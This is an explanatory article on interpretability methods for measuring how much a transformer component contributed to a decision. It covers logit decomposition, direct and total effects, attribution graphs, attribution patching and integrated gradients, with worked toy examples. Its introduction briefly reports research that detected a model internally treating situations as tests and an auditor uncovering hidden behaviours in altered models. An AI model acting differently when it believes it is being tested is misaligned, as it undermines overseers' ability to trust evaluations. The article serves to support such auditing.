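# Measuring how much a component contributed to a transformer's decision: which definitions an audit can rely on

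## What it means to ask how much a component contributed

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. It takes in a text and computes a score for every word or piece of a word that could come next. This computation involves thousands to billions of small parts. Interpretability researchers, who study how these networks work inside, often want to know how much one part contributed to a given output.

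"Contributed" has several meanings in this research. Some researchers measure the size of what a part produces, or how far it points towards the chosen answer. Others take a gradient, the rate at which the answer's score changes as the part's output changes. Others switch the part off and see what changes. Another definition is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Statisticians have a similar, older argument about how to divide a prediction's success among overlapping predictors.

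People who oversee AI systems want contribution scores because a model's written output is becoming a weaker guide to what produced it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a post on the work of the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) reports that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on identifying which factors drove a decision. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated its internal activity into text and found signs, absent from its written output, that it was treating some situations as tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons partly by what they contribute to the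 output, and these neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. Translation into text shows what a model represents, but not how much that representation affected the output, which contribution scores are meant to estimate.

### From tokens to scores

A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each part of the network that acts at a token's position then adds its own vector to that one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Earlier layers affect later ones through the stream, which does no processing itself.

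Attention heads and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, or feed-forward layers) do the adding. An attention head collects information from the streams at the current and earlier positions and adds a transformed version of it at the current position. Only attention heads move information between positions. An MLP layer works within a single position and consists of neurons, each of which adds one fixed vector multiplied by the neuron's current activation. Heads in the same layer work independently and their outputs are summed, so we can talk about the vector that one head wrote. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes this separability as the property that after-the-fact interpretation of transformers generally relies on.

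A component is any part whose output one can isolate in this way, whether a head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a learned feature. A learned feature is a pattern in the model's activity that a separately trained network has picked out. Even small models have many components. The main test model in Oskin (2026), *Through the Looking Glass*, has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and 3,072 neurons, and a stream 768 numbers wide. Oskin splits each head into 64 channels and counts 46,080 components.

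After the last layer, a normalisation step divides the stream by a measure of its own size. An output matrix then turns the result into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. Since the final stream is a sum, each logit is a sum as well:

logit(t) = (x·uₜ + c₁·uₜ + c₂·uₜ + …) / σ

Here x is the original token vector, c₁, c₂ and so on are the vectors the components added at that position, and uₜ is the column of the output matrix for token t, with the normalisation's learned scaling folded in. The divisor σ comes from the normalisation step. In RMSNorm, a common variant, it is the square root of the average squared entry of the final stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the sum with a separate term for every head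 and MLP layer.

The formula has two problems. First, the divisor σ depends on the whole stream, so a change to one component changes the scaling of all the others. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by holding σ at its value from the original run, which makes the logits exactly linear in the components' outputs. Second, every component takes the stream as its input, so c₂ may depend on c₁, and the formula doesn't show that dependence. This problem is harder to remove, and it causes most of the difficulty in defining a contribution.

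### Four choices behind every score

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) state the problem formally in *AtP*. In their formulation, a component's contribution score always depends also on someone's choice of the list of components, the number that represents the behaviour, the values to compare with, and the set of inputs to average over.

A component's measured contribution depends first on how the network is divided into components, and no division is preferred. McGrath and colleagues work with whole layers and concede that this is probably too coarse. Kramár and colleagues use single neurons at single token positions, which gives 2.7 billion components for DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Oskin counted how many components it takes to make up 90 percent of what heads and neurons together add to the predicted token's logit. The median was 53 with heads split into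 channels and 24 with heads left whole. Changing the division also raised attention's apparent share from 27 to 45 percent in the same model.

The output number needs care because a logit has no absolute scale. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The usual remedy is to use the logit margin, which is the logit of the chosen output minus the logit of a stated alternative. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses Paris minus Rome for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". Oskin gives a mechanical reason for preferring the margin. Removing components shrinks the final stream, so the normalisation step divides by a smaller number and all the logits inflate together. Taking a difference cancels that inflation. On Oskin's own model, the raw logit and the margin disagreed about the direction of an effect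 in a median of 3 percent of cases, but on models that other people had trained, the disagreement reached 45 percent.

Probabilities are a worse measure of a component's contribution than the margin between two logits. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that a component adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the margin also rises when the alternative's logit falls, so an intervention that merely damages the model can look like support for the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. The choice of alternative also determines what the margin leaves out. In their example, "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a head that promotes both names equally scores zero on Mary minus John, even if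 the model would not have produced a name at all without it.

Measuring a component's contribution also requires a reference value, which replaces the component's actual output in the comparison. Researchers commonly use zero, the component's average output over a sample of inputs, or its output on some other input. The architecture defines no "off" state for a component, and Oskin notes that it gives no reason to prefer any of these values.

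Taking the reference from another input usefully narrows the question. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. If the reference comes from "The Louvre is in", the scores identify components that process the landmark. Components that respond only to the sentence being in English have the same output on both prompts and score zero. If the reference comes from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro", the scores instead highlight components that process language, and those that recall the city may score zero.

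The choice of reference affects some results more than others. Zhang and Nanda studied where GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, recalls facts, using 145 pairs of prompts. They disrupted the subject of each sentence, restored the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers at a time, and measured how much of the right answer came back. When they disrupted the subject with random noise, recovery peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped in a different subject, the peak nearly vanished. Across the settings they tried, noise gave a peak two to five times as high. Oskin, by contrast, removed the highest-scoring components of the small model under all three common references and found that the same predictions changed, to within seven percentage points. Neither finding establishes how sensitive a result will be for a new model or task, so an auditor has to check.

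Finally, a score can describe one decision or many. Kramár and colleagues define a contribution as an average over pairs of prompts, and then take the absolute value. Under that definition, a component that raises the margin by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half scores 0. For their fast estimate of the same quantity, they take absolute values before averaging, so the component would score 2. Investigating a single incident requires the score for that decision. A claim about how a model generally behaves requires an average, which applies only to the kind of prompt included in it. For instance, Oskin's counts come from predictions to which the model gave at least 30 percent probability, and less confident predictions depend on more components.

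### What an auditor may be asking

With those choices fixed, "how much did it contribute?" can still mean several different things. Would the output have changed without the component? Would the component have been enough on its own? What share of the total is due to it? Through what path did it affect the output?

A thought experiment by Heimersheim and Nanda shows the difference between a necessary component and a sufficient one. Two heads feed a third component, and only that component affects the output directly. If the third component responds only when both heads are active, disabling either head destroys the behaviour, so each is necessary. Restoring just one of them in a disrupted run does not bring the behaviour back. If one active head is enough, restoring either head brings the behaviour back, so each is sufficient. Neither is necessary, because when one is disabled the other still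 triggers the third component. In that second case, an auditor who only tested the effect of disabling each head would wrongly conclude that neither contributed.

*reward-lens* (2026) presents a toolkit for reward models, which score other models' answers. The toolkit has separate tests for a component's necessity and sufficiency. To test for necessity, the user overwrites the component's output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected one. To test for sufficiency, the user copies the output in the other direction.

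A component late in the network can look sufficient on its own only because its value includes the results of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head carries "Nobel" forward to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Copying the neuron's normal value into a disrupted run restores the answer without the head, because that value already reflects the head's output from the normal run.

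Oskin asked three of these questions about the same predictions and got three different median counts. Measured by share, 53 components made up ninety percent of the score. Removing the top 13 was enough to change the prediction. Eight were enough to produce it when every other component at that position was set to zero and the rest of the text was processed as normal. Eight is an upper bound, since the search may have missed smaller sets. Eight components drawn at random did not produce the prediction in any of the 115 cases tested. Finding one sufficient set does not rule out others. When Oskin started the search from a different place, it usually succeeded again, and in a fifth of those cases the new set shared no components with the first.

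### Direct effect, total effect and completeness

The question about routes needs two definitions, which McGrath and colleagues take from the study of causation. Both start by changing a component's output from its actual value to the reference value. For the total effect, one recomputes everything that comes after the component and records the change in the margin. For the direct effect, one holds every other component at the output it had on the original run and records the change that remains:

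total effect = margin(component at reference, later components recomputed) − original margin

direct effect = margin(component at reference, all other components held fixed) − original margin

With these signs, a helpful component has a negative effect, because removing it lowers the margin. Contribution scores usually reverse the sign so that a positive score means support.

If σ also stays fixed and the reference is zero, the direct effect has the same size as the component's term in the sum that gives the logit difference between the chosen token and the alternative. Only components at the position where the model makes its prediction have such a term. A component's output at an earlier position can affect that prediction only through an attention head, so its direct effect is zero even if it was important.

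McGrath and colleagues measured both effects in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, on prompts that called for a fact. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. The last layers' effects were almost entirely direct, since they have few later components to act through. Ranking layers by direct effect would therefore make the early layers look unimportant. Oskin acknowledges that the count of 53 has the same limit, because it can never include a component that acts only by changing later ones. The total effect can also mislead. Kramár and colleagues treat it as the direct effect plus an indirect effect through later components, and the two can nearly cancel. A component that adds 5 to the margin directly and causes later components to subtract 5 has a total effect of zero.

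To say what share of a decision each component contributed, the contributions must also be complete, meaning that they sum to the output minus the output at the reference. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and statisticians speak of a proper decomposition. Without it, a statement such as "this head accounts for a fifth of the decision" has no clear meaning, because the components' shares need not add up to the whole.

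The terms in the logit formula are complete by construction, once σ is fixed and the original token vector counts as its own term. The effects of removing components one at a time are generally not complete. In the earlier example of two heads that feed a third component, suppose the behaviour to be explained is 1 unit of margin. If the third component needs both heads, removing either one lowers the margin by 1, so the two effects add up to 2. If either head is enough, removing just one leaves the margin unchanged, so the two effects add up to 0.

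### A small example

A network with three components is small enough to work through by hand under any definition. Components A and B feed a later stage S, which adds their outputs, caps the sum at 1 and multiplies it by 4. Component C bypasses S and lowers the margin by 1 for each unit of its output:

margin = 4 × min(1, A + B) − C

| Component | Output | Reference value | Length of the vector it writes | Route to the margin |
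|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | through S |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | through S |
| C | 1 | 0 | 3 | direct |

A and B sum to 1.5, which the cap reduces to 1, so S adds 4 to the margin. C subtracts 1, leaving a margin of 3. With all three components at their reference value of zero, the margin is 0. A complete set of contributions must therefore add up to 3.

C writes the longest vector of the three, but it moves the margin by only 1 because most of the vector points in directions that don't affect the choice between the two outputs. Real models also contain heads that, like C, consistently work against the right answer, and Heimersheim and Nanda describe it as an unsolved problem how to judge an analysis that leaves them out. The cap is a simple form of redundancy, because once A and B together reach 1, more output from either doesn't change S.

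## Measuring what a component writes: vector norms and projections onto the output

A component affects the rest of the network only through the vector it adds to the residual stream, so simple contribution scores describe that vector. They measure its length, its closeness to the total, or its projection onto the direction of the chosen output. Researchers first tried an even simpler measure, the attention weights.

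### From attention weights to vector lengths

An attention head computes a weight for every position it reads from. The weights are positive and add up to 1, but a large weight doesn't always mean a large influence. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found that heads in BERT, an early Google language model, put very large weights on the token that separates two passages, and that changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions.

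Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explained why. They wrote the head's output at position i as a sum over the positions j that it reads from:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, xⱼ is the vector at position j, and W_V, b_V and W_O are learned parameters. The vector f(xⱼ) is what position j would contribute to the sum if its attention weight were 1. If f(xⱼ) is very short, position j adds almost nothing to the sum, even with a large weight. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measured ‖αf(x)‖, the length (or norm) of the weighted and transformed vector.

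On 992 Wikipedia sequences, the separator and punctuation tokens had the largest attention weights in BERT but contributed little by this measure. For the separator, larger weights tended to go with shorter transformed vectors f(x), so the two offset each other (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06. Rarer words also had longer transformed vectors (rank correlation 0.75), while attention weights were unrelated to how common a word was. Common words therefore contribute less in BERT because their transformed vectors are shorter, which the weights alone don't show.

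The same problem appears in GPT-2 small. *Every Component Is a Lookup* traced credit for a prediction back to the input tokens. When the method split each head's credit among positions using attention weights alone, the start-of-text marker ranked first on 32 percent of one set of 50 prompts. When it also accounted for what the head copied from each position, the marker never ranked first.

Kobayashi and colleagues also ran a test with known answers, in which they trained a German-to-English translation model and tried to recover which German word corresponded to each English one. In the best layer, picking the word with the largest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8 percent, and picking the one with the longest vector gave 25.0 percent. That result was for the English word the model had just taken in; for the word it was about to produce, the layer with the longest vectors on average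 had an error rate of 83 percent. Long vectors showed that the layer was moving a lot of information, but not that the information concerned the next output.

MLP layers are harder to treat this way because they apply a nonlinear function to the sum of their inputs, and the result doesn't split into one piece per input. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) divided the result using integrated gradients, which average the function's slope along a straight path from zero to the actual input. The pieces add up exactly to the function's output, and their lengths can serve as scores.

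These scores tracked how much each input token contributed to each position's vector after each step in the layer. The MLPs changed the pattern of contributions, but the steps after them undid much of the change. In most layers of BERT and GPT-2, the vector already in the stream was more than twice as long as the one the MLP added. The MLP's output also had unusually large values in a few dimensions, which the next normalisation step tended to shrink. On a scale where 0 means no change in the ranking of contributions, the MLPs' average effect was 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2. Without the 1 percent of dimensions that normalisation shrank most, the effect fell to 0.09 and 0.02. The norm of an MLP's output therefore includes much that the next step removes.

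A partial remedy is to measure the vector's length after the receiving component's input weights have transformed it. *Every Component Is a Lookup* does this for connections into MLP layers. In five Pythia models (a family of open research models) with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, ranking components within a layer by the resulting scores gave much the same order as ranking them by the damage from cutting those connections, with average rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.96. This is good evidence that a length measured this way can identify strong connections, but the length still doesn't show which output a connection favours.

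### Closeness to the sum

Lengths also fail when vectors cancel. Suppose three components write (5, 0), (−5, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum is (0, 1), which is what the third one wrote, but by length the first two each count five times as much as the third.

Distance-based measures instead score each part by its proximity to the sum, as Ferrando and colleagues describe. ALTI, a 2022 method for tracing how tokens mix, works this way, and so does Information Flow Routes, which Ferrando and Voita published in 2024 to trace routes through a whole model. The score in Information Flow Routes is:

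proximity = max(‖sum‖₁ − ‖sum − part‖₁, 0)

The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. In the example, the first two components score 0 and the third scores 1, which is the result we want.

The formula can also give every part a score of 0. If two parts are 3 and −2, their sum is 1, and both score 0 because each is further from 1 than 0 is. A part that opposes the sum also gets the same score as one unrelated to it.

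More importantly for an audit, the formula doesn't include the output being explained. *Every Component Is a Lookup* showed this on sentences with three different names. Information Flow Routes gave one name's token 7.2 percent of the credit for predicting that same name, and the same share for predicting a different one. The paper's own method, which starts from a chosen output, gave 23.9 and 8.7 percent, respectively. Proximity scores can show where information flowed, but an auditor can't use them to explain why a model chose one answer over another.

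### Projecting onto the output

Direct logit attribution starts from the output. With the normalisation divisor σ frozen, it scores each component by its term in the logit sum. For a logit margin, that is the component's vector c multiplied by a single output direction d:

contribution = c · d, with d = (u_chosen − u_alternative) / σ

The vectors u are again columns of the output matrix, and the contributions add up to the margin if the original token vector and any constant terms are included. Some models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the stream's average entry before dividing. Because that subtraction is linear, only the divisor has to be held constant, as Ferrando and colleagues note.

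The dot product also shows how projection differs from a norm:

c · d = ‖c‖ × ‖d‖ × cos θ

The norm ‖c‖ measures the length of the vector c that a component writes but ignores the angle θ between c and the output direction. The projection of c onto the output direction is zero when c is at right angles to it, however long c is, and negative when c points the other way.

If there is no natural alternative token, one can subtract the average column of the output matrix, so that the score measures how much a component raises the token's logit relative to the average token's. *Every Component Is a Lookup* tested AttnLRP, a method that distributes a prediction's score over the input tokens by fixed rules, with and without this subtraction. GPT-2's raw logits are often around −100, an offset that has no effect on the probabilities. Without the subtraction, AttnLRP's scores explained this offset,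 and its token rankings passed a token-removal test on only 6 percent of examples. With the subtraction, they passed on 99 percent.

In the three-component network from before, ranking by norm puts C first but doesn't show that C works against the chosen output. Projection assigns −1 to C, 4 to the later stage S, and 0 to both A and B because they affect the margin only through S. These values add up to the correct margin of 3.

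The sum is complete, but all the credit for what A and B supplied goes to S. An auditor would learn which stage wrote the decision to the output, but not where the decision came from. Early layers of real models lose credit in the same way.

Even with completeness, a component's share of the margin can also fall outside the range of 0 to 100 percent. S accounts for 133 percent of the margin and C for −33 percent. These shares become extreme when large contributions cancel. If one component adds 50 to a margin and another subtracts 47, the first accounts for 1,667 percent of the remaining 3. Such pairs occur because some MLP layers erase what earlier components wrote. It is safer to report contributions in the margin's own units, with the positive and negative totals shown separately.

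### Passing the credit backwards

To credit A and B fully, we have to divide S's 4 between them, but S contains a nonlinear step. Two recent methods handle such steps by fixing parts of the network at their values from the actual run, so that the rest is linear and can be written as a sum.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built attribution graphs in this way. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers using learned features, only a few of which are active at once. When the transcoder replaced the MLPs in their 18-layer research model, the model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. They therefore added the missing differences for each prompt as "error nodes", and froze the attention weights and normalisation divisors. The resulting "local replacement model" reproduces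 the original output exactly. But the corrections are specific to the prompt, so the match holds only for that input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.

Inside this frozen model, the strength of the link from a source feature s to a target feature t is:

link = (activation of s) × (total linear weight from s to t)

A link's total weight covers every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The weights of the links into a feature add up to the feature's input before its activation function. This calculation is direct logit attribution repeated at every feature, with the feature's input direction in place of the output direction.

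The repetition can reveal intermediate steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered Austin, and the graph for that answer contained a route from features for Dallas, through features for Texas, to features that promote the word Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model answered Sacramento. Projecting only onto the output would have favoured the last features in the chain.

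*Every Component Is a Lookup* introduces UNPACK, a method that assigns credit to the model's own heads and neurons without training a second network. It treats attention weights and neuron activations as fixed selections and starts from each component's projection onto the output. It divides an MLP neuron's credit among earlier components in proportion to what each supplied to the neuron's input. For an attention head, it gives one third of the credit to whatever supplied the copied content and two thirds to whatever determined where the head attended. Attribution graphs leave out what determined where the head attended. The researchers chose this split into equal thirds, though, and a different split would give different scores.

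Applied to the small example, with S treated as a single neuron, this rule divides S's 4 in the ratio of A's and B's outputs, 1 to 0.5:

| Component | Length of vector | Projection | Credit passed back through S | Unsigned influence in a graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2.67 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.27 |
| C | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0.20 |
| S | not specified | 4 | passed on to A and B | 0.80 |

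The third column of scores again adds up to 3. The last column uses Ameisen and colleagues' procedure for deciding which parts of a graph to keep. They ignore the signs of the links, scale the links into each node so that they add up to 1, and multiply along every route to the output. In this column C appears to support the answer modestly, so an auditor who wants to know what opposed a decision has to check the signed links.

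Dividing credit in proportion also goes wrong when inputs nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has 1 unit of credit to pass on, and two components supplied +10 and −9 to its input. Their shares are 10 and −9, and such numbers grow with each further step. UNPACK prevents this by setting a minimum size for the divisor. With the paper's default setting, the shares become 0.66 and −0.59, which add up to only 0.07, so most of the credit is lost. The method's token rankings passed on all 15 test prompts with this limit, but did no better than chance without it. Because the limit stops the scores from adding up exactly, an auditor should check how much credit is missing before calling them complete.

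### How much of the computation a graph covers

Attribution graphs have two quality scores. The completeness score measures what share of the input to the graph's nodes comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, whose content nobody can interpret. It gives more weight to more influential nodes. The stricter replacement score measures how much of the input tokens' influence on the output travels only through features. Neither score tests completeness in the sense of whether contributions add up, since the links in a graph can add up perfectly even when most of them start at error nodes.

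For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The replacement score is lower because losses compound at each step. If a fifth of the input at each step comes from error nodes, a two-step route keeps only 64 percent. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for building these graphs, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

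These figures depend on what counts as explained. Researchers usually prune a graph before reading it, and anything they remove counts as error. On one prompt, the completeness score of Ameisen and colleagues' graph fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a version of the score that counts only the features its procedure has grouped. A completeness score in an audit report therefore means little without its definition and the size of the graph.

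### What the frozen parts leave out

A high score still doesn't cover the parts of the model that the method froze. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended and correctly chose option B, 1945. According to the graph, it chose B because of a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)" and was active on the correct option. The graph omits the step an auditor would ask about, which is how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that information acted through the attention weights, which the method froze.

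By default, the graph also omits inactive features, although their inactivity can decide the outcome. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answered therefore requires knowing what suppressed the "can't answer" features. Error nodes can also dominate a graph. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

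The credits that remain after freezing describe the run that took place, and they can predict a different run only if the frozen parts stay as they were. In the small example, A receives 2.67 of the credit. If A's output fell by half, a calculation that held S's selection fixed would predict a drop of 1.33 in the margin. In the actual network, A and B would still add up to 1, S would still supply 4, and the margin would not change.

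Ameisen and colleagues tested how well such predictions hold in a real model by switching off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. A feature's influence through all routes predicted the change in the output better than its direct link to the output did, and both predicted it better than the size of its activation. That supports the move from size to projection to backward accounting. But the experiments kept the attention weights frozen, as the graphs do. The researchers also warn that direct links between features are almost certain to pass such a test, so the effects further along are more informative. Those effects matched the predictions less well with distance. One layer after a change, the frozen model and the original responded in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), and the discrepancies then grew from layer to layer.

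Credit can also be large for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. *Every Component Is a Lookup* studied sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where GPT-2 small has to produce the name that occurs only once. Earlier intervention experiments had identified the heads responsible. The paper traced the credit flowing into the heads that suppress the repeated name, then did the same on matched sentences in which no name repeats. The share of credit going to a layer 3 head that detects repetition fell from 4.4 to 0.2 percent, while the share going to a first-layer head with no known role in the task rose from 13.9 to 14.4 percent.

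On the original sentences alone, the first-layer head would have looked three times as important as the head that detects the repetition. The comparison showed that this was misleading, because the first-layer head contributed about the same amount whether or not the task was present. The check needs a second set of prompts that differs only in the behaviour under study, and for some tasks no such set exists.

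## Gradient measures: local slope, attribution patching and integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the margin changes with a component's output. It includes the responses that attribution graphs hold fixed, but only the responses to a very small change in that output.

Auditors usually care about a larger change, such as replacing a component's output with its output on a contrasting prompt. Activation patching measures the effect of that replacement directly, by rerunning the rest of the model. A gradient can estimate it. Write c for the component's actual output, c′ for the reference value and M for the margin. If the margin changed in a straight line as the component's output moved from c to c′, then

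M(c′) = M(c) + (c′ − c) · ∂M/∂c

In a real network this holds only approximately. Rearranging it gives an estimate of the component's contribution, with a positive sign for support:

M(c) − M(c′) ≈ (c − c′) · ∂M/∂c

The right-hand side is attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2022. If σ is frozen and a component has no later components to act through, the gradient ∂M/∂c is the output direction d. With a reference of zero, the score equals direct logit attribution. For an earlier component, the gradient also includes the effects along every route through later components, so the score estimates the total effect.

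Attribution patching is attractive because it needs far less compute than activation patching. Activation patching takes one forward pass per component, so covering every neuron on the 1,024-token Chinchilla prompt would take 2.7 billion passes. Attribution patching covers them all with two forward passes, one on each prompt to record the components' outputs, and one backward pass. The backward pass applies the chain rule from the margin towards the input and produces the gradient for every component on the way.

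Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter, ranking components by the size of the estimate and then running activation patching on the top candidates. The second step exposes overestimates, but a component whose estimate was too low may never be tested, so their work concentrates on these misses. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the filter found the most important components with less computation than the alternatives they tried, such as patching components in random groups. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages. They tested how well the estimates rank components, not whether the sizes are right, so an auditor can use the scores to decide what to test but shouldn't report them as measures of how much each component contributed.

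They also expect the estimate to work better for neurons and heads than for whole layers, because replacing a layer's output is a bigger change. Results from another group support this. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution patching with activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which the model has to name the person receiving an object. The correlation between the two was 0.006 for the outputs of whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Large.

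### Where the slope is flat

In the three-component network, A and B together exceed the cap in S, so the gradient gives A and B a score of 0 and C a score of −1. The scores add up to −1, although the margin is 3. B's score happens to match what activation patching would give, because A reaches the cap without B. But A's score is wrong, since setting A to 0 leaves only B's 0.5 and lowers the margin by 2.

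Kramár and colleagues found many misses of this kind among the queries and keys of attention heads. A head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it can read from, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. When only one key changes, the weight on its position follows an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid). Suppose the sigmoid's input is 6, where the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat. If the contrasting prompt changes the input to −2, the weight drops by 0.88 to 0.12, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.02.

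Their repair is to recompute the softmax with the replaced query or key, and to use the gradient only from the attention weights onwards:

score = Σⱼ (actual weight j − recomputed weight j) × ∂M/∂(weight j)

Doing this for every query and key together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. For MLP neurons, they score the activation function's output rather than its input, so the estimate doesn't have to approximate that nonlinearity.

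### Effects that nearly cancel

The other kind of miss occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component adds 10 to the margin directly and causes a later layer to subtract 8, for a total effect of 2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimate becomes 10 − 10 = 0, and the component drops to the bottom of the ranking.

Kramár and colleagues' repair for this, GradDrop, recomputes the estimates once for each of the model's L layers. Each time, it sets the gradient through one layer to zero, so that no effect can pass through that layer. It then averages the absolute values:

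score = 1/(L − 1) × Σ |estimate with layer ℓ dropped|

The divisor is L − 1 rather than L because dropping the component's own layer always removes its estimate. In a model with 12 layers, dropping the later layer that subtracts 8 leaves an estimate of 10, and dropping any of the other eleven gives 0. The score is 10/11, or about 0.9, which is below the true effect of 2 but may be enough to get the component tested.

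GradDrop needs a backward pass for every layer, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves the computation. The evidence that it fixes cancellation specifically is mixed. In a test on Pythia-12B's neurons with one prompt pair, two of the three worst misses it corrected had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so something else must have caused its miss, perhaps cancellation between indirect routes.

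Attribution patching with both repairs is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for a single pair of prompts, which is what an auditor investigating one incident would have. Cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt pair, so averaging over many pairs already reduces it. For averages, they recommend only the softmax repair for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons.

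### Bounding what the estimates miss

AtP\* can still miss effects, and patching every remaining component to find them would require the computation it is meant to avoid. Kramár and colleagues instead estimate how large a missed effect could be. In each trial, they patch a random selection of components together and record the change in the output. For each component, they then subtract the average change in trials that excluded it from the average change in trials that included it.

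A statistical test (Welch's t-test) shows whether these data rule out an effect of a given size θ or more. The AtP\* paper applies it to every component outside the top of its ranking (the top 1,024 in its experiments). The bound is the smallest θ that the test rules out for all of these components. An auditor could report, for example, that with 99 percent confidence no component left off the list changes the output by more than θ.

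The bound assumes that effects roughly add up when several components change together. A and B break this assumption. Patching B alone does nothing, but patching it along with A lowers the margin by a further 2. If each trial patched a tenth of the components at random, the method would put B's effect at 0.2 on average. Kramár and colleagues show that, when components interact in pairs, the error equals the sum of a component's interactions multiplied by the fraction patched. Patching fewer components per trial therefore reduces the error, but requires more trials for the same confidence.

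### Averaging the slope along a path

The gradient also depends on where one measures it. At the reference, where A and B are both 0, S is below its cap and the margin rises by 4 for each unit of either. Gradients measured there give A a score of 4 and B a score of 2. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures its gradients at the contrasting prompt because it estimates the effect of restoring a component in a disrupted run. In the small network, the scores add up to −1 when measured at the actual run and to 5 when measured at the reference, while the true change is 3.

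Integrated gradients averages the slope between these two points. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed it for dividing a prediction among a network's inputs. Applied to components, it moves all of them together in a straight line from their reference values to their actual values:

IGᵢ = (cᵢ − cᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂cᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at c′ + α(c − c′)

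The contributions are complete, and the proof takes two lines. Let g(α) be the margin when every component is a fraction α of the way along the line. Then the chain rule gives the first line, and integrating it from 0 to 1 gives the second:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (cᵢ − cᵢ′) · ∂M/∂cᵢ

Σᵢ IGᵢ = g(1) − g(0) = M(c) − M(c′)

In the small network, A + B equals 1.5α along the line and reaches the cap when α is two thirds. The slope for both A and B is 4 before that point and 0 after it, so the average slope is 2.67. Multiplying this average by each output gives 2.67 for A and 1.33 for B.

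| Component | Gradient at the actual run | Gradient at the reference | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 2.67 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1.33 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | −1 | 5 | 3 |

These numbers equal the credit passed back through S in proportion to its inputs. The two methods agree here because A and B keep the same ratio along a straight line from zero.

In practice, one approximates the integral by computing the gradient at a series of steps and averaging the results. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5 percent of the true change in output, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the sum and adding steps if it is too far off. A correct sum shows that the approximation has converged, but not that it divides the change sensibly among the components.

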